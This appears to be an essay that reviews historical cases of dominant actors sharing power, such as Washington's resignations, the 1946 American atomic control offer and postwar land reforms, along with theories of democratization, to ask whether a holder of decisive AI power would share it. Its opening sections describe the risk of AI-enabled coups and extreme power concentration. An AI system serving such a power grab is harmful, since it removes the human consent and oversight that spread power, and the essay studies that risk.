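# When Dominant Powers Gave Up Advantage, and Whether a Holder of Decisive AI Power Would

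## What counts as voluntarily giving up power

A dominant actor is a state, group or person that can, at the time, impose its will on the others concerned. Most keep their advantage for as long as they can. Historians remember a few for sharing or surrendering an advantage they could apparently have kept, and five cases are the usual examples.

George Washington resigned command of the American army in December 1783, after the war of independence, and left the presidency in 1797 without seeking a third term. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and to dispose of its own weapons. In the same years it built alliances and institutions, including the United Nations and NATO, in which weaker states had a voice and it accepted some limits on its own conduct. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the governments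 of Japan and Taiwan forced landlords to give up land above a fixed limit so that its tenants could buy it. Juan Carlos of Spain inherited wide powers from the dictator Francisco Franco in 1975, and by the end of 1978 a constitution had made his role largely ceremonial.

These cases are the closest thing we have to evidence on whether an actor that gained uncontestable power from artificial intelligence would choose to share it. How much we can learn from them depends on what each actor actually gave up and whether it had a choice.

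### Decisive AI power

Decisive AI power means an AI advantage large enough for its holder to prevail over all others combined and keep that position. Nobody has held anything like it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

Rulers so far, even dictators, have also relied on soldiers, civil servants and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. That dependence spreads power through a society whether the ruler likes it or not. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses on the risk that a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person, and would then need nobody's consent.

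The definition requires a power both to prevail and to keep its position. 80,000 Hours points out that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. A government run by AI systems could also go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. If only one power remained in the world, no foreign rival could unseat it.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* draws the natural comparison with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when Washington could in theory have used its lead to become an unchallengeable world government. But the monopoly met at most the first half of the definition. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, acknowledged in a June 1946 speech that another country might need only several years to produce a bomb (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Soviet Union tested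 its first bomb in 1949. An actor who expects to lose an advantage within a few years faces a different choice from one who expects to keep it permanently.

### Why sharing might matter

A holder of decisive AI power could be generous without sharing any of that power. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which most people are materially better off than the very richest are now but have no political say. Under pluralism, by contrast, people with different values each control a real share of resources and decisions.

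One argument for preferring pluralism to a kindly ruler rests on moral trade, in which parties with different values make exchanges that leave each better off by its own standards. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill develop the argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In their smallest example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. In their largest, most people want a future that common sense would recognise as a utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each group would get something close to the best future it can imagine.

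Such bargains work because the parties want different things. Some people may care about having resources in our own solar system while others don't mind where theirs are, and some may want goods soon while others are willing to wait. The same resources can also serve two sets of values. For example, people who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom might agree to create a society of beings with both. A minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds might greatly improve it by trading with a majority that is merely indifferent.

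None of this can happen if one actor owns everything, since the others then have nothing to offer. Moorhouse and MacAskill also assume that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value, so they worry that a ruler whose values are slightly off could miss most of it. If many people hold power, it is more likely that at least one of them holds the right view, whatever it is, and can bargain for it than if only a handful do.

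How much sharing power adds to the value of the future depends on whether a single ruler would work out what makes a future valuable and then pursue it. Sharing power adds little if he would, but could add most of the value if he wouldn't. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the Forethought essay thought that even a world dictator would do this, given enough reflection and good advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it. People who begin from different values and reflect in different ways may end up further apart than they started. A ruler may also pick AI advisers that never question his outlook, much as politicians now pick advisers who broadly agree with them, or he may learn what would be best and not care.

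Sharing power has its own dangers. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them to extort concessions from someone who cares about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such threats, if carried out, could destroy most of the gains from trade. Trade also yields little when each party wants every available resource for its own highly specific purpose. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but grants that a sole AI developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety and that fewer people could misuse dangerous technology. The case for pluralism therefore depends heavily on whether the people who share power can prevent threats.

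### When a choice is voluntary

A dominant actor gives something up voluntarily if it could feasibly have kept it. The test is what would have happened if the actor had refused.

How voluntarily a holder gives up power depends on what it would have lost by refusing. Suppose one family owns the only well in a valley, sells water to its neighbours, and one summer opens the well to everybody. If armed neighbours had surrounded the house that morning, the family had no real alternative. If the neighbours had only begun to dig their own well, which might reach water in ten years or never, the family could have kept charging for at least a decade. Its decision was then largely voluntary, though the digging probably influenced it. If there was no other water to find and nobody to fear, the decision was fully voluntary.

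Voluntariness is a matter of degree and is separate from motive. An actor may share power out of calculation and still do so voluntarily. Seven conditions bear on why actors share power (threat, expected decline, need for cooperation, means of binding, safe exit, burden borne by others, and a motive of reputation or conviction). Of these, only a severe threat comes close to removing the choice.

The two land reforms show why it matters who was choosing. Only Japan's was the work of an American occupation, though both are often described that way. In Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *SCAPIN-411* (1945), issued on 9 December, the occupation headquarters ordered the Japanese government to submit a programme by 15 March 1946 for transferring land from absentee owners to the people who worked it. The Japanese government was in no position to refuse, and the Americans who freely chose to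 give the order did not own the land.

Nobody occupied Taiwan in this sense. Its government was the Kuomintang, the Chinese Nationalist party, which had taken over the island from Japan in 1945 and fled there in 1949 after losing the mainland to the Communists. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, describe a programme that the Nationalist government enacted and American aid largely paid for. Taiwan Today credits a Nationalist general, Chen Cheng, with starting the first stage, a cap on rents, in 1949. American advice came through the Joint Commission on Rural Reconstruction, which had three Chinese commissioners and two American ones, according to USAID's *Joint Commission on Rural Reconstruction, Taiwan* (2003). The reform is easy to mistake for an occupier's because this commission was so closely involved. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists’ Own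 Medicine*, say at one point that a semi-governmental body with American funding carried out the 1953 redistribution, and elsewhere attribute the reform to the Kuomintang.

The Kuomintang could have left Taiwan's landlords alone, but its leaders thought that would be dangerous. They believed they had lost the mainland largely because they had lost the peasants' support, and in 1947 their troops had killed thousands while putting down an uprising on Taiwan itself. American support for land reform did not guarantee it, since the governments of India, the Philippines and South Vietnam also had that support and, as Chiang and colleagues note, carried out reform only in part.

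### Four distinctions

Even where an actor had a choice, praise for its generosity can blur what it did. Four distinctions help.

An offer to give up power is some evidence of what an actor was willing to do, but it is weaker evidence than a completed transfer, because whoever makes the offer also sets the conditions and gives up nothing if the others decline. In his speech, Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after governments had agreed on a system of control, brought it into effective operation and fixed punishments for violators. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that ten members of the commission voted for the report containing his proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and the plan failed. A history by the US Department of Energy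 dates the plan's effective end to early 1947 and adds that the United States went on expanding its arsenal.

**An office and the power behind it.** Washington resigned his commission to Congress at Annapolis on 23 December 1783, intending to live as a private citizen, according to Mount Vernon, his preserved estate. Letters from people who thought the country needed him drew him back to the Constitutional Convention in 1787 and then to the presidency. In July 1798, sixteen months after leaving the presidency, he again accepted command of the army, on condition that he choose its other generals, Mount Vernon reports. In 1799 the governor of Connecticut urged him to run for president again, and he declined. He had kept his influence after leaving each post. Juan Carlos, by contrast, kept the throne but gave up the powers attached to it.

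The land reforms in Japan and Taiwan mostly took land from other people rather than from the reformers themselves. The American occupiers owned no Japanese farms. The Kuomintang had few ties to Taiwan's landed families, which is one reason Chiang and colleagues give for the lack of resistance to its reform. It paid the landlords in bonds and shares of state companies, and Kim and Wang report that both were worth less than their official value. But the Taiwanese government also sold farmers public land that it could have kept, much of it confiscated from Japanese colonists and sugar companies. It ordered the outright transfer of the state sugar company's land in 1952 only after pressure from American advisers, one of whom appealed directly to President Chiang Kai-shek.

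**Some gifts of power can be taken back.** Taiwan's land law barred most recipients from selling for ten years, and officials checked regularly that large holdings did not form again. In Japan, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers asked for cheap credit and stable crop prices so that new owners would not sink back into tenancy. The atomic offer included both a gift that could be taken back and one that could not. A country that stops making bombs can start again, but it cannot recall knowledge once others have it, which may be why Baruch tied most disclosures to ratification of a treaty. This distinction matters most for decisive AI power. An actor able to prevail over everyone else combined could take back land, money or voting rights at will. It would lose that ability only by handing over part of the AI advantage itself.

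| Case | Offer or completed transfer | Office or power | Whose advantage | Could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic offer, 1946 | Offer only | Power | Its own | Weapons yes, knowledge no |
| American postwar order | Completed in part | Some freedom of action; the underlying power stayed | Its own | Largely yes |
| Washington, 1783 and 1797 | Completed | Office | His own | In practice yes; he resumed command in 1798 |
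| Juan Carlos, 1975 to 1978 | Completed | Power; he kept the throne | His own, by inheritance from Franco | With difficulty after 1978 |
| Land reform: Japan | Completed | Landlords' property; the occupiers kept their authority | The landlords' | With difficulty |
| Land reform: Taiwan | Completed | Property; the Kuomintang kept its rule | Mostly the landlords', partly the state's | With difficulty |

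Only Juan Carlos completed a transfer of his own power that he could not easily have reversed. He had held that power for just three years, and how free he was to keep it is debatable.

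## Theories of why a dominant actor would share

Most theories of why the powerful share began as attempts to explain the spread of the vote. At the start of the nineteenth century, narrow elites controlled most Western governments, and a century later most Western countries let all men vote. This is puzzling, because the wealthy must have foreseen that poorer voters would want to tax them. Later writers applied similar reasoning to ruling parties and to states that win wars. Nearly all of these theories assume that whoever holds power is selfish, and describe circumstances in which they would do better by giving some of it away.

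### A ruler's calculation

Suppose a ruler receives 100 a period, in money or anything else he values, and counts a payment one period away as worth 0.95 of the same payment today. If he shares nothing, his subjects have a 10% chance each period of overthrowing him, after which he gets nothing. Sharing lowers that chance to 1%.

A ruler who keeps everything values next period's 100 at 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of its face value, because he may not be there to collect it. He values the following payment at 0.855² of its face value, and so on. The whole stream is worth 100 + 85.5 + 73.1 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.855), or about 690.

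If he instead gives away a fraction s of his income, he keeps 100(1 − s) each period but is much more likely to go on receiving it. The multiplier rises to 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the stream is worth 100(1 − s) / (1 − 0.9405), or about 1,681(1 − s). That is more than 690 as long as s is below about 59%, so a ruler with no concern for anyone else would give up more than half his income on these terms.

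How much he will give up depends on how much safer that makes him. If sharing only halves the risk, to 5%, the most he would give up falls to about a third. If he faces no risk whether he shares or not, keeping everything is worth 2,000 and sharing is worth 2,000(1 − s), so he loses by sharing anything.

This arithmetic assumes that the subjects stop rebelling once they are offered a share. They would stop only if they expected the share to continue.

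### The commitment problem

A ruler facing an angry crowd has a strong incentive to promise it half his income, but he loses the incentive to pay once the crowd has gone home. The crowd can foresee this and may overthrow him while it has the chance. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because its maker could break it later without penalty.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built an influential theory of democratization around this problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority, and each period brings either calm or crisis. In a crisis, which comes with probability q, the poor could seize the elite's property, although the fighting would destroy some of it. In calm periods, a revolution would gain them nothing.

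Once everyone knows which kind of period it is, the elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does, the change is permanent, and from then on the poor set taxes as high as they can without driving people to shift their work out of the tax collector's reach. If the elite keeps power, it sets the tax itself. It may pay the poor something to get through a crisis, but nothing in calm periods. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

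An example with invented numbers shows why q matters. Suppose a poor person earns 10 a period, the highest workable tax would add another 10, and a successful revolution would bring 16 a period for ever. Democracy gives the poor 20 every period, so they prefer it to revolution. Under elite rule they can get 20 in a crisis but only 10 in calm. With the same discount factor of 0.95 as before, the best offer the elite can make in a crisis without giving up power is worth a steady income of 20 − 0.95 × (1 − q) × 10 a period.

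If crises come in four periods out of five, that works out at 18.1, and the poor have no reason to revolt. If crises come in one period out of five, it is 12.4, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote or expect to get it soon. The dividing line in this case is a q of about 0.58.

A more frequent threat from the poor makes democracy less likely. If the threat is constant, the elite's promises are already credible, because it will face the same threat next year. If there is no threat, the elite need not concede anything. It gives up power over future decisions only when the threat is real but occasional, because the poor know their present strength won't last and demand a lasting concession.

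The original paper drew the dividing line too sharply. Poor people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis may settle for a transfer in this one, so the elite can sometimes delay reform. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper in 2018. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that the correction concerned the proposition that sets out this result.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its rulers responded by creating a welfare state while keeping power. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote. The contrast is not quite that clear, because all German men over 25 could vote after 1870. But their parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote.

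Russia offers a better test. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies called zemstvos, which could levy taxes and fund schools and health care. The law fixed the number of peasant seats in each of 365 districts, and the peasants' share varied widely. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compares that share with records of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863. Peasants got less representation where they had rebelled more often, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts and many rival theories do not.

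But the theory failed a further test. If an assembly guarantees peasants a share of public money, their capacity to rebel should matter most where there is no assembly, since only fear would make the authorities pay there. Dower and colleagues found the opposite when they looked at the spread of rural schools. So something other than credible promises may explain where the seats went, and perhaps the government didn't want to give power to the peasants it trusted least.

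If the theory is right, the historical record should show unrest shortly before reform, the vote going to the people who caused the unrest, and redistribution towards them afterwards. The evidence for unrest is good. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of voting rights around the world, concludes that extensions of the vote to the lower classes were a response to revolutionary threats. Britain's Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, followed riots in Hyde Park the previous summer.

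The reformers' motives are harder to establish. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the bill that became the Reform Act of 1832, as saying he wanted to prevent a revolution. Martin Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread Grey.

Even a vote is an imperfect guarantee. The model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, but Acemoglu and Robinson dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), where the rich can mount a coup. They have the most reason to do so in very unequal societies, where democracy costs them the most. Such a society may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Inequality therefore makes it harder both for an elite to buy peace without sharing power and for anyone to trust that the sharing will last.

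### Locking in an advantage before it fades

The ruler in the example could count on 100 a period for as long as he survived, but an advantage often shrinks. Suppose nobody threatens him, but rivals are catching up and his income will fall by 5% a period whatever he does. Keeping everything is then worth only about 1,026. If he can use his present strength to secure a fixed share of the original 100 forever, he gains as long as he gives up less than 49% of that 100.

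G. John Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, applies similar reasoning to states that have just won a major war. The winner can use its new power to dominate the others, leave them to their disputes, or build an order they will accept. To build such an order, it has to persuade weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does this by joining institutions that restrict how it can use its power and so, in Ikenberry's phrase, "limit the returns to power". In return, the weaker states bind themselves to rules that favour the winner, which gives up some gains now for more secure gains later.

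Ikenberry asks why weaker states that expect the victor to decline would accept this bargain instead of waiting for a better deal. In the example above, if everything the ruler loses passes to his rivals, and they are as patient as he is, they will accept no less than 49%. That is also the most he would offer, so neither side gains from an agreement. Both sides can gain only if an agreement creates something extra to divide, such as the savings from avoiding constant quarrels, or if the weaker side needs help or protection too urgently to wait.

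On this theory, victors should bind themselves more when their lead is larger, since they can more easily give up immediate gains and weaker states are more eager to restrain them. They should also bind themselves more when the states involved are democracies, because outsiders can see how a democracy makes decisions and try to influence them, and its commitments are harder to abandon than a single ruler's. Ikenberry finds the clearest case in the American settlement after 1945. But the prediction about the size of the lead can't hold without limit, because a state whose lead was overwhelming and certain to last would have no need to lock in its gains.

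Ruling parties sometimes face a comparable choice at home. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, point out that military officers leave office when they hand over to an elected government, whereas a party can hold free elections and win them. A dictatorship's ruling party may therefore open the political system from a position of strength, because it expects to do well under the new rules.

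Slater and Wong think a dominant party shares power when it is strong enough to expect victory but has had a clear warning that its power has peaked. The warning might be a poor result in a rigged election, an economic crisis, protests against the party's right to rule, or a foreign patron's threat to withdraw support. The party's leaders must then also conclude that reform is the best way to stay in power.

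Timing matters a great deal because a party at its peak sees no reason to take the risk, while one that has waited too long can expect defeat and perhaps punishment. Slater and Wong call the period in between the "bittersweet spot" and say a party can reach it without facing imminent overthrow.

They argue that the ruling parties in Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia each conceded democracy confident that they would not lose power. They admit that Indonesia is the most controversial of their three cases. Its ruling party, Golkar, allowed free elections in 1999 after a financial crisis and while still associated with a discredited dictator, but it joined every coalition government from then until they wrote. *The Strength to Concede* (2013), the journal article that developed the argument, adds that such parties exist to stay in power and need not care whether they do so as dictators.

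The theory predicts that incumbents will reform early and usually win the first free elections, and it implies that they give up less than they appear to. Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022) quotes the political scientist Michael Miller, who thinks democratization is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible. According to a review in Inside Story, Slater and Wong's later book describes Asian elites who expected stability, and even outright victory, to continue after reform. Such a party gives up certainty more than power, although it accepts a real risk of losing later.

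A related idea is that a party may extend the vote to people it expects to support it. Some historians explain the 1867 Reform Act this way, since a Conservative, Benjamin Disraeli, pushed it through after opposing a milder Liberal bill. Acemoglu and Robinson are unconvinced, because the Conservatives lost the next election and the Act had expanded the electorate by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where the party was strong. They think Disraeli regarded reform as unavoidable and tried to limit the damage.

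### Gaining from other people's cooperation

A ruler may still need other people even if nobody threatens him and his advantage will never fade. Suppose his subjects work harder when they keep part of what they produce, so that sharing raises total output from 100 to 150. Giving up a share s is then worth 3,000(1 − s) to him, against 2,000 for keeping everything, so he gains by giving up anything less than a third. At exactly a third he breaks even, because he gives away 50 of the 150 and keeps 100. If he also faces the threat in the first example, he would give up as much as 73%.

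Some economists use this logic to explain why rulers accept limits on what they can seize. Farmers who expect a ruler to take their land or harvest will invest less in it. He could promise not to, but the commitment problem arises again. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, 2004) summarises Fleck and Hanssen's argument that democracy solved this problem in parts of ancient Greece, and was more likely to emerge where crops needed heavy investment. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) similarly argues that elites give others secure property rights to encourage investment.

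In Lizzeri and Persico's own theory, the elite extends the vote to make politicians behave better, even though the new voters neither threaten the elite nor work any harder as a result.

In a hypothetical country, 100 people have one coin each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. If the government spends all 100 coins on a sewer system, everyone gets a benefit worth three coins. One party promises the sewers, while its rival promises to tax away everyone's coin and give slightly more than three coins to each of 33 voters. The rival wins by 33 votes to 17. Those 33 members of the elite are about as well off as they would have been with sewers, and the other 17 have nothing.

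If all 100 people can vote, a party that wanted to buy a majority would have to give more than three coins each to 51 people, and there aren't enough coins. Both parties therefore promise sewers. Nobody in the old elite is noticeably worse off, and 17 of its members are much better off. If the elite's members don't know beforehand who will be among the lucky 33, they all have reason to support the wider vote.

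In the full model, the elite is no longer unanimous, but a majority of it may favour extending the vote if the public good is valuable enough. Without a public good, every member of the elite opposes any extension, because new voters would take a share of the same money. The elite also loses more as it admits more people.

Lizzeri and Persico think that the growth of British cities made public goods more valuable. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832, and it spread beyond poor districts. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which one would not expect if the elite had extended the vote to buy off the poor.

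Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise a later period. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the later figure also reflects the First World War. Between 1906 and 1914 the government introduced pensions and unemployment insurance. Some of this delay makes sense, because the 1832 Act mainly gave votes to the middle class and workers had to wait until 1867 and 1884. The demand for public goods seems to explain the decades after 1832 better, while the threat of unrest is more convincing for the later reforms. Lizzeri and Persico regard the two theories as complementary.

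In another group of theories, which Daniel Treisman describes in *Democracy by mistake* (2020), elites grant political rights so that ordinary people will fight, and afterwards so that they will put down their weapons. The sociologist Max Weber thought democracy triumphed in Europe because elites needed the masses to fight and had to give them political power along with arms. The commitment problem helps explain why soldiers might want votes and not just promises of money, since a government that no longer needs an army can easily break its promises to the men who served in it.

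If these theories are correct, rights should expand during or after wars, or when war seems likely, and should go to the groups that do the fighting. This pattern is hard to distinguish from a response to revolution, because lost wars produce both armed men and unrest. Sweden stayed out of the First World War and still conceded full democracy in 1918, amid an economic crisis, mass protests and fear of revolutions like those in Russia and Germany. Treisman compared several of these models with every democratization since 1800 and thinks deliberate choices of any kind may explain up to about a third of the cases.

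### Reputation and conviction

A ruler may also value sharing for its own sake. If he faces no threat and needs nobody, giving up 20% of an income of 2,000 costs him 400. He will do it only if being admired for sharing, or believing it is right, matters more to him than the 400.

A ruler who shares because he thinks it is right may do so without an audience, but one who shares to be admired wants something for himself and depends on an audience whose opinion he values, even if that audience is posterity. A reputation can also have practical value, since a government known for keeping its word will find it easier to borrow money or make alliances. Restraint for that purpose belongs with the bargains described above.

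If reputation or conviction matters, we would expect rulers to sometimes share with people who cannot threaten them or offer them anything, and not to take back what they gave once they safely could. We would also expect reforms to follow changes in what people admire or believe.

Acemoglu and Robinson reject one version of this theory, that Enlightenment ideas persuaded European elites that it was unjust to exclude most people from politics. Their main objection is timing. Educated Europeans were reading Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratized much later than Britain and France, and usually after unrest. This is a good argument against ideas as the main cause, but it doesn't show that ideas had no effect. An elite that has begun to doubt its right to rule may give in to pressure that earlier generations would have met with force.

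Women's suffrage may be a better example. Acemoglu and Robinson think changing values explain most of it in Britain, because the suffragettes were disruptive but never posed a serious threat of revolution, and giving women the vote did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. *Conquered or Granted?*, however, attributes women's suffrage to electoral calculation. A concession made without a threat is therefore not necessarily generous.

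### The seven conditions

Taken together, the models help to explain why the seven conditions named earlier make sharing more likely.

| Condition | Meaning | Is it a matter of self-interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A real chance of losing the advantage by revolt, war or coup if it is not shared | Yes |
| Expected decline | The holder believes its advantage will shrink whatever it does | Yes |
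| Need for cooperation | The holder depends on the work, taxes, soldiers or consent of those who would receive a share | Yes |
| Means of binding | Institutions make a concession hard to take back | Not a motive, but selfish bargains depend on it |
| Safe exit | The holder is confident that life, property and standing will be secure afterwards | Not a motive, but its absence is a selfish reason to refuse |
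| Cost borne by others | What is shared belongs to a third party | Not a motive; it makes sharing cheap |
| Reputation or conviction | The holder wants to be admired for sharing, or thinks it right | Reputation largely; conviction no |

The need for a means of binding comes from the commitment problem. If the subjects in the first example expect the ruler to take back his gift, they will keep rebelling, his risk will stay at 10%, and he will gain nothing from giving it. Institutions that bind the ruler protect the people who receive a share, and they also let him get something in return for it.

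The example assumed that sharing made the ruler safer, but without a safe exit it may not. A dictator who gives up command of the police may face a trial, or revenge from people he once imprisoned. If his chance of losing everything is still 10% each period, he again gains nothing by sharing. The ruling parties that Slater and Wong describe concede early partly because they can still expect to avoid trials and revenge.

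None of the models specifically covers giving away other people's property, but the effect is simple to calculate. If the ruler calms his subjects with a third party's land, he keeps his full 100 a period while his risk falls from 10% to 1%. The value of his position rises from 690 to 1,681, however much land he hands over. The third party might also be a successor, since an ageing ruler can concede powers that he would not have lived to use.

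The conditions can also work against each other. A severe threat makes sharing more attractive but may remove any hope of a safe exit. Strong institutions make a promise believable, but a ruler unsure about the future may hesitate to make a promise he can't take back. Conviction is the only one of the seven motives that doesn't depend on anyone else, now or later. It is also the hardest to identify, since rulers who share out of fear or calculation have good reason to say they acted on principle.

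## The American offer to give up the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The Americans who debated whether to give up the atomic bomb left memoranda, letters and minutes, so we can compare what they said in public with what they told each other. Under their most ambitious plan, an international body would have owned the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material, and the United States would eventually have had no bombs.

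### How a warning became a policy

The idea of international control came from scientists, more than a year before the first test. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to open talks on controlling the technology, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these years for lessons about governing technologies such as AI. They report that Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt when they met, but Roosevelt had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

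Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped direct American wartime science, made a more calculating case in September 1944. They argued that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted scientific information to circulate freely under international inspection, but manufacturing and military details to stay secret.

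After Hiroshima the idea became a public cause, and scientists from the bomb project formed groups to campaign for it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed a version to the Cabinet in September 1945, just before he retired. Under his plan, the Soviets would not build a bomb, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bombs it had. Some of those present thought he wanted to give the bomb to Moscow. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first took a harder line, but he accepted the idea by December after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets.

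That month in Moscow, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a history for a congressional committee, the Americans wanted the commission to proceed by stages. The Soviets accepted this mainly in exchange for tying the commission closely to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The talks later stalled over both the stages and the veto.

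### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee recruited five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, did much of the drafting. Their work appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

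The consultants began from the fact that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve many of the same steps. If countries ran their own plants and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended. This would also require a great many inspectors, and the consultants thought Americans would resent them as much as anyone else would.

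Their solution was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own all uranium and thorium and operate every dangerous plant itself. A uranium mine or a large reactor in anyone else's hands would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Countries could still do research and generate electricity under licence, using "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be hard to turn into a weapon because it contained another isotope. Other scientists soon criticised denaturing as impractical, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped.

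The plan contained no punishments. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have plants of their own. Acheson and Conant described the arrangement mainly as a way to provide warning, because a country that wanted a bomb would have to do something conspicuous first, giving its rivals time to respond.

The consultants wanted to leave the transition to the negotiators, but Acheson's committee insisted that the consultants discuss it. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its army home while the Soviet Union kept a large one, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out in as much detail as possible, in case another country cheated. The consultants wrote the section on stages reluctantly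 because they worried it would signal distrust.

The section they produced set no timetable. It assured readers that the United States would have the advantage if the system collapsed during the transition, because the working plants and the people with experience of running them were in America. In his covering letter, Acheson added that the country need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some stage, but he did not say which.

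### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman needed someone Congress would trust to present the plan, and in March 1946 he chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. He took most of his advisers from banking, and he reduced the Authority's role in mining so that more of the industry could stay privately owned.

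Baruch's most important addition was punishment for violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces, he called for penalties for possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He proposed that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape these penalties, and he accepted that the ultimate penalty might be war. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought it unworkable in the politics of the time.

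Abolishing the veto probably would not have made anyone safer. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, without a Security Council vote. The demand to abolish the veto also reversed an earlier American position. According to Wu, American officials had insisted on a veto when they negotiated the UN Charter because they would not let an international body order American troops into action without American consent.

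Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would then discuss sharing scientific information and another how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before it had any way to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe say historians think the Soviets made the proposal for propaganda and did not expect the Americans to accept it. The Soviets later offered periodic inspections of the plants that a country declared, but almost no way to find undeclared ones.

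In the autumn, a committee of scientists from the commission's member countries reported that they had found no technical reason why control would be impossible. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviets abstained from the vote on the commission's first report at the end of December, on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. A second report, in September 1947, added detail but changed few minds, and in its third, in May 1948, the commission declared an impasse. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

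### Who would have to move first

The two governments disagreed most about the order of events. Baruch left the exact stages to the treaty, but his speech and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report imply roughly this sequence.

| Step | What the United States does | What the Soviet Union does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Explains enough of the science for others to understand the plan | Nothing new | American: disclosures may help a rival |
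| Treaty and creation of the Authority | Supplies what the Authority needs to start work; may keep making bombs | Accepts penalties it cannot veto | Soviet: the majority in the new body leans towards Washington |
| Survey of uranium and thorium | Gives up little | Admits inspectors and reveals its deposits | Soviet: loses its secrecy while the other side keeps its bombs |
| Transfer of dangerous plants | Hands over its plants and the knowledge needed to run them | Gives up any plants of its own | Both: either might seize plants on its territory |
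| Full operation | Stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Remains without bombs | American: faces the Soviet army without its main deterrent |

The survey was the most dangerous step for the Soviet Union. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of how far their research had progressed and of how much uranium they had. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Washington was asking to see both Soviet cards before it decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have abandoned the process after the survey and lost very little.

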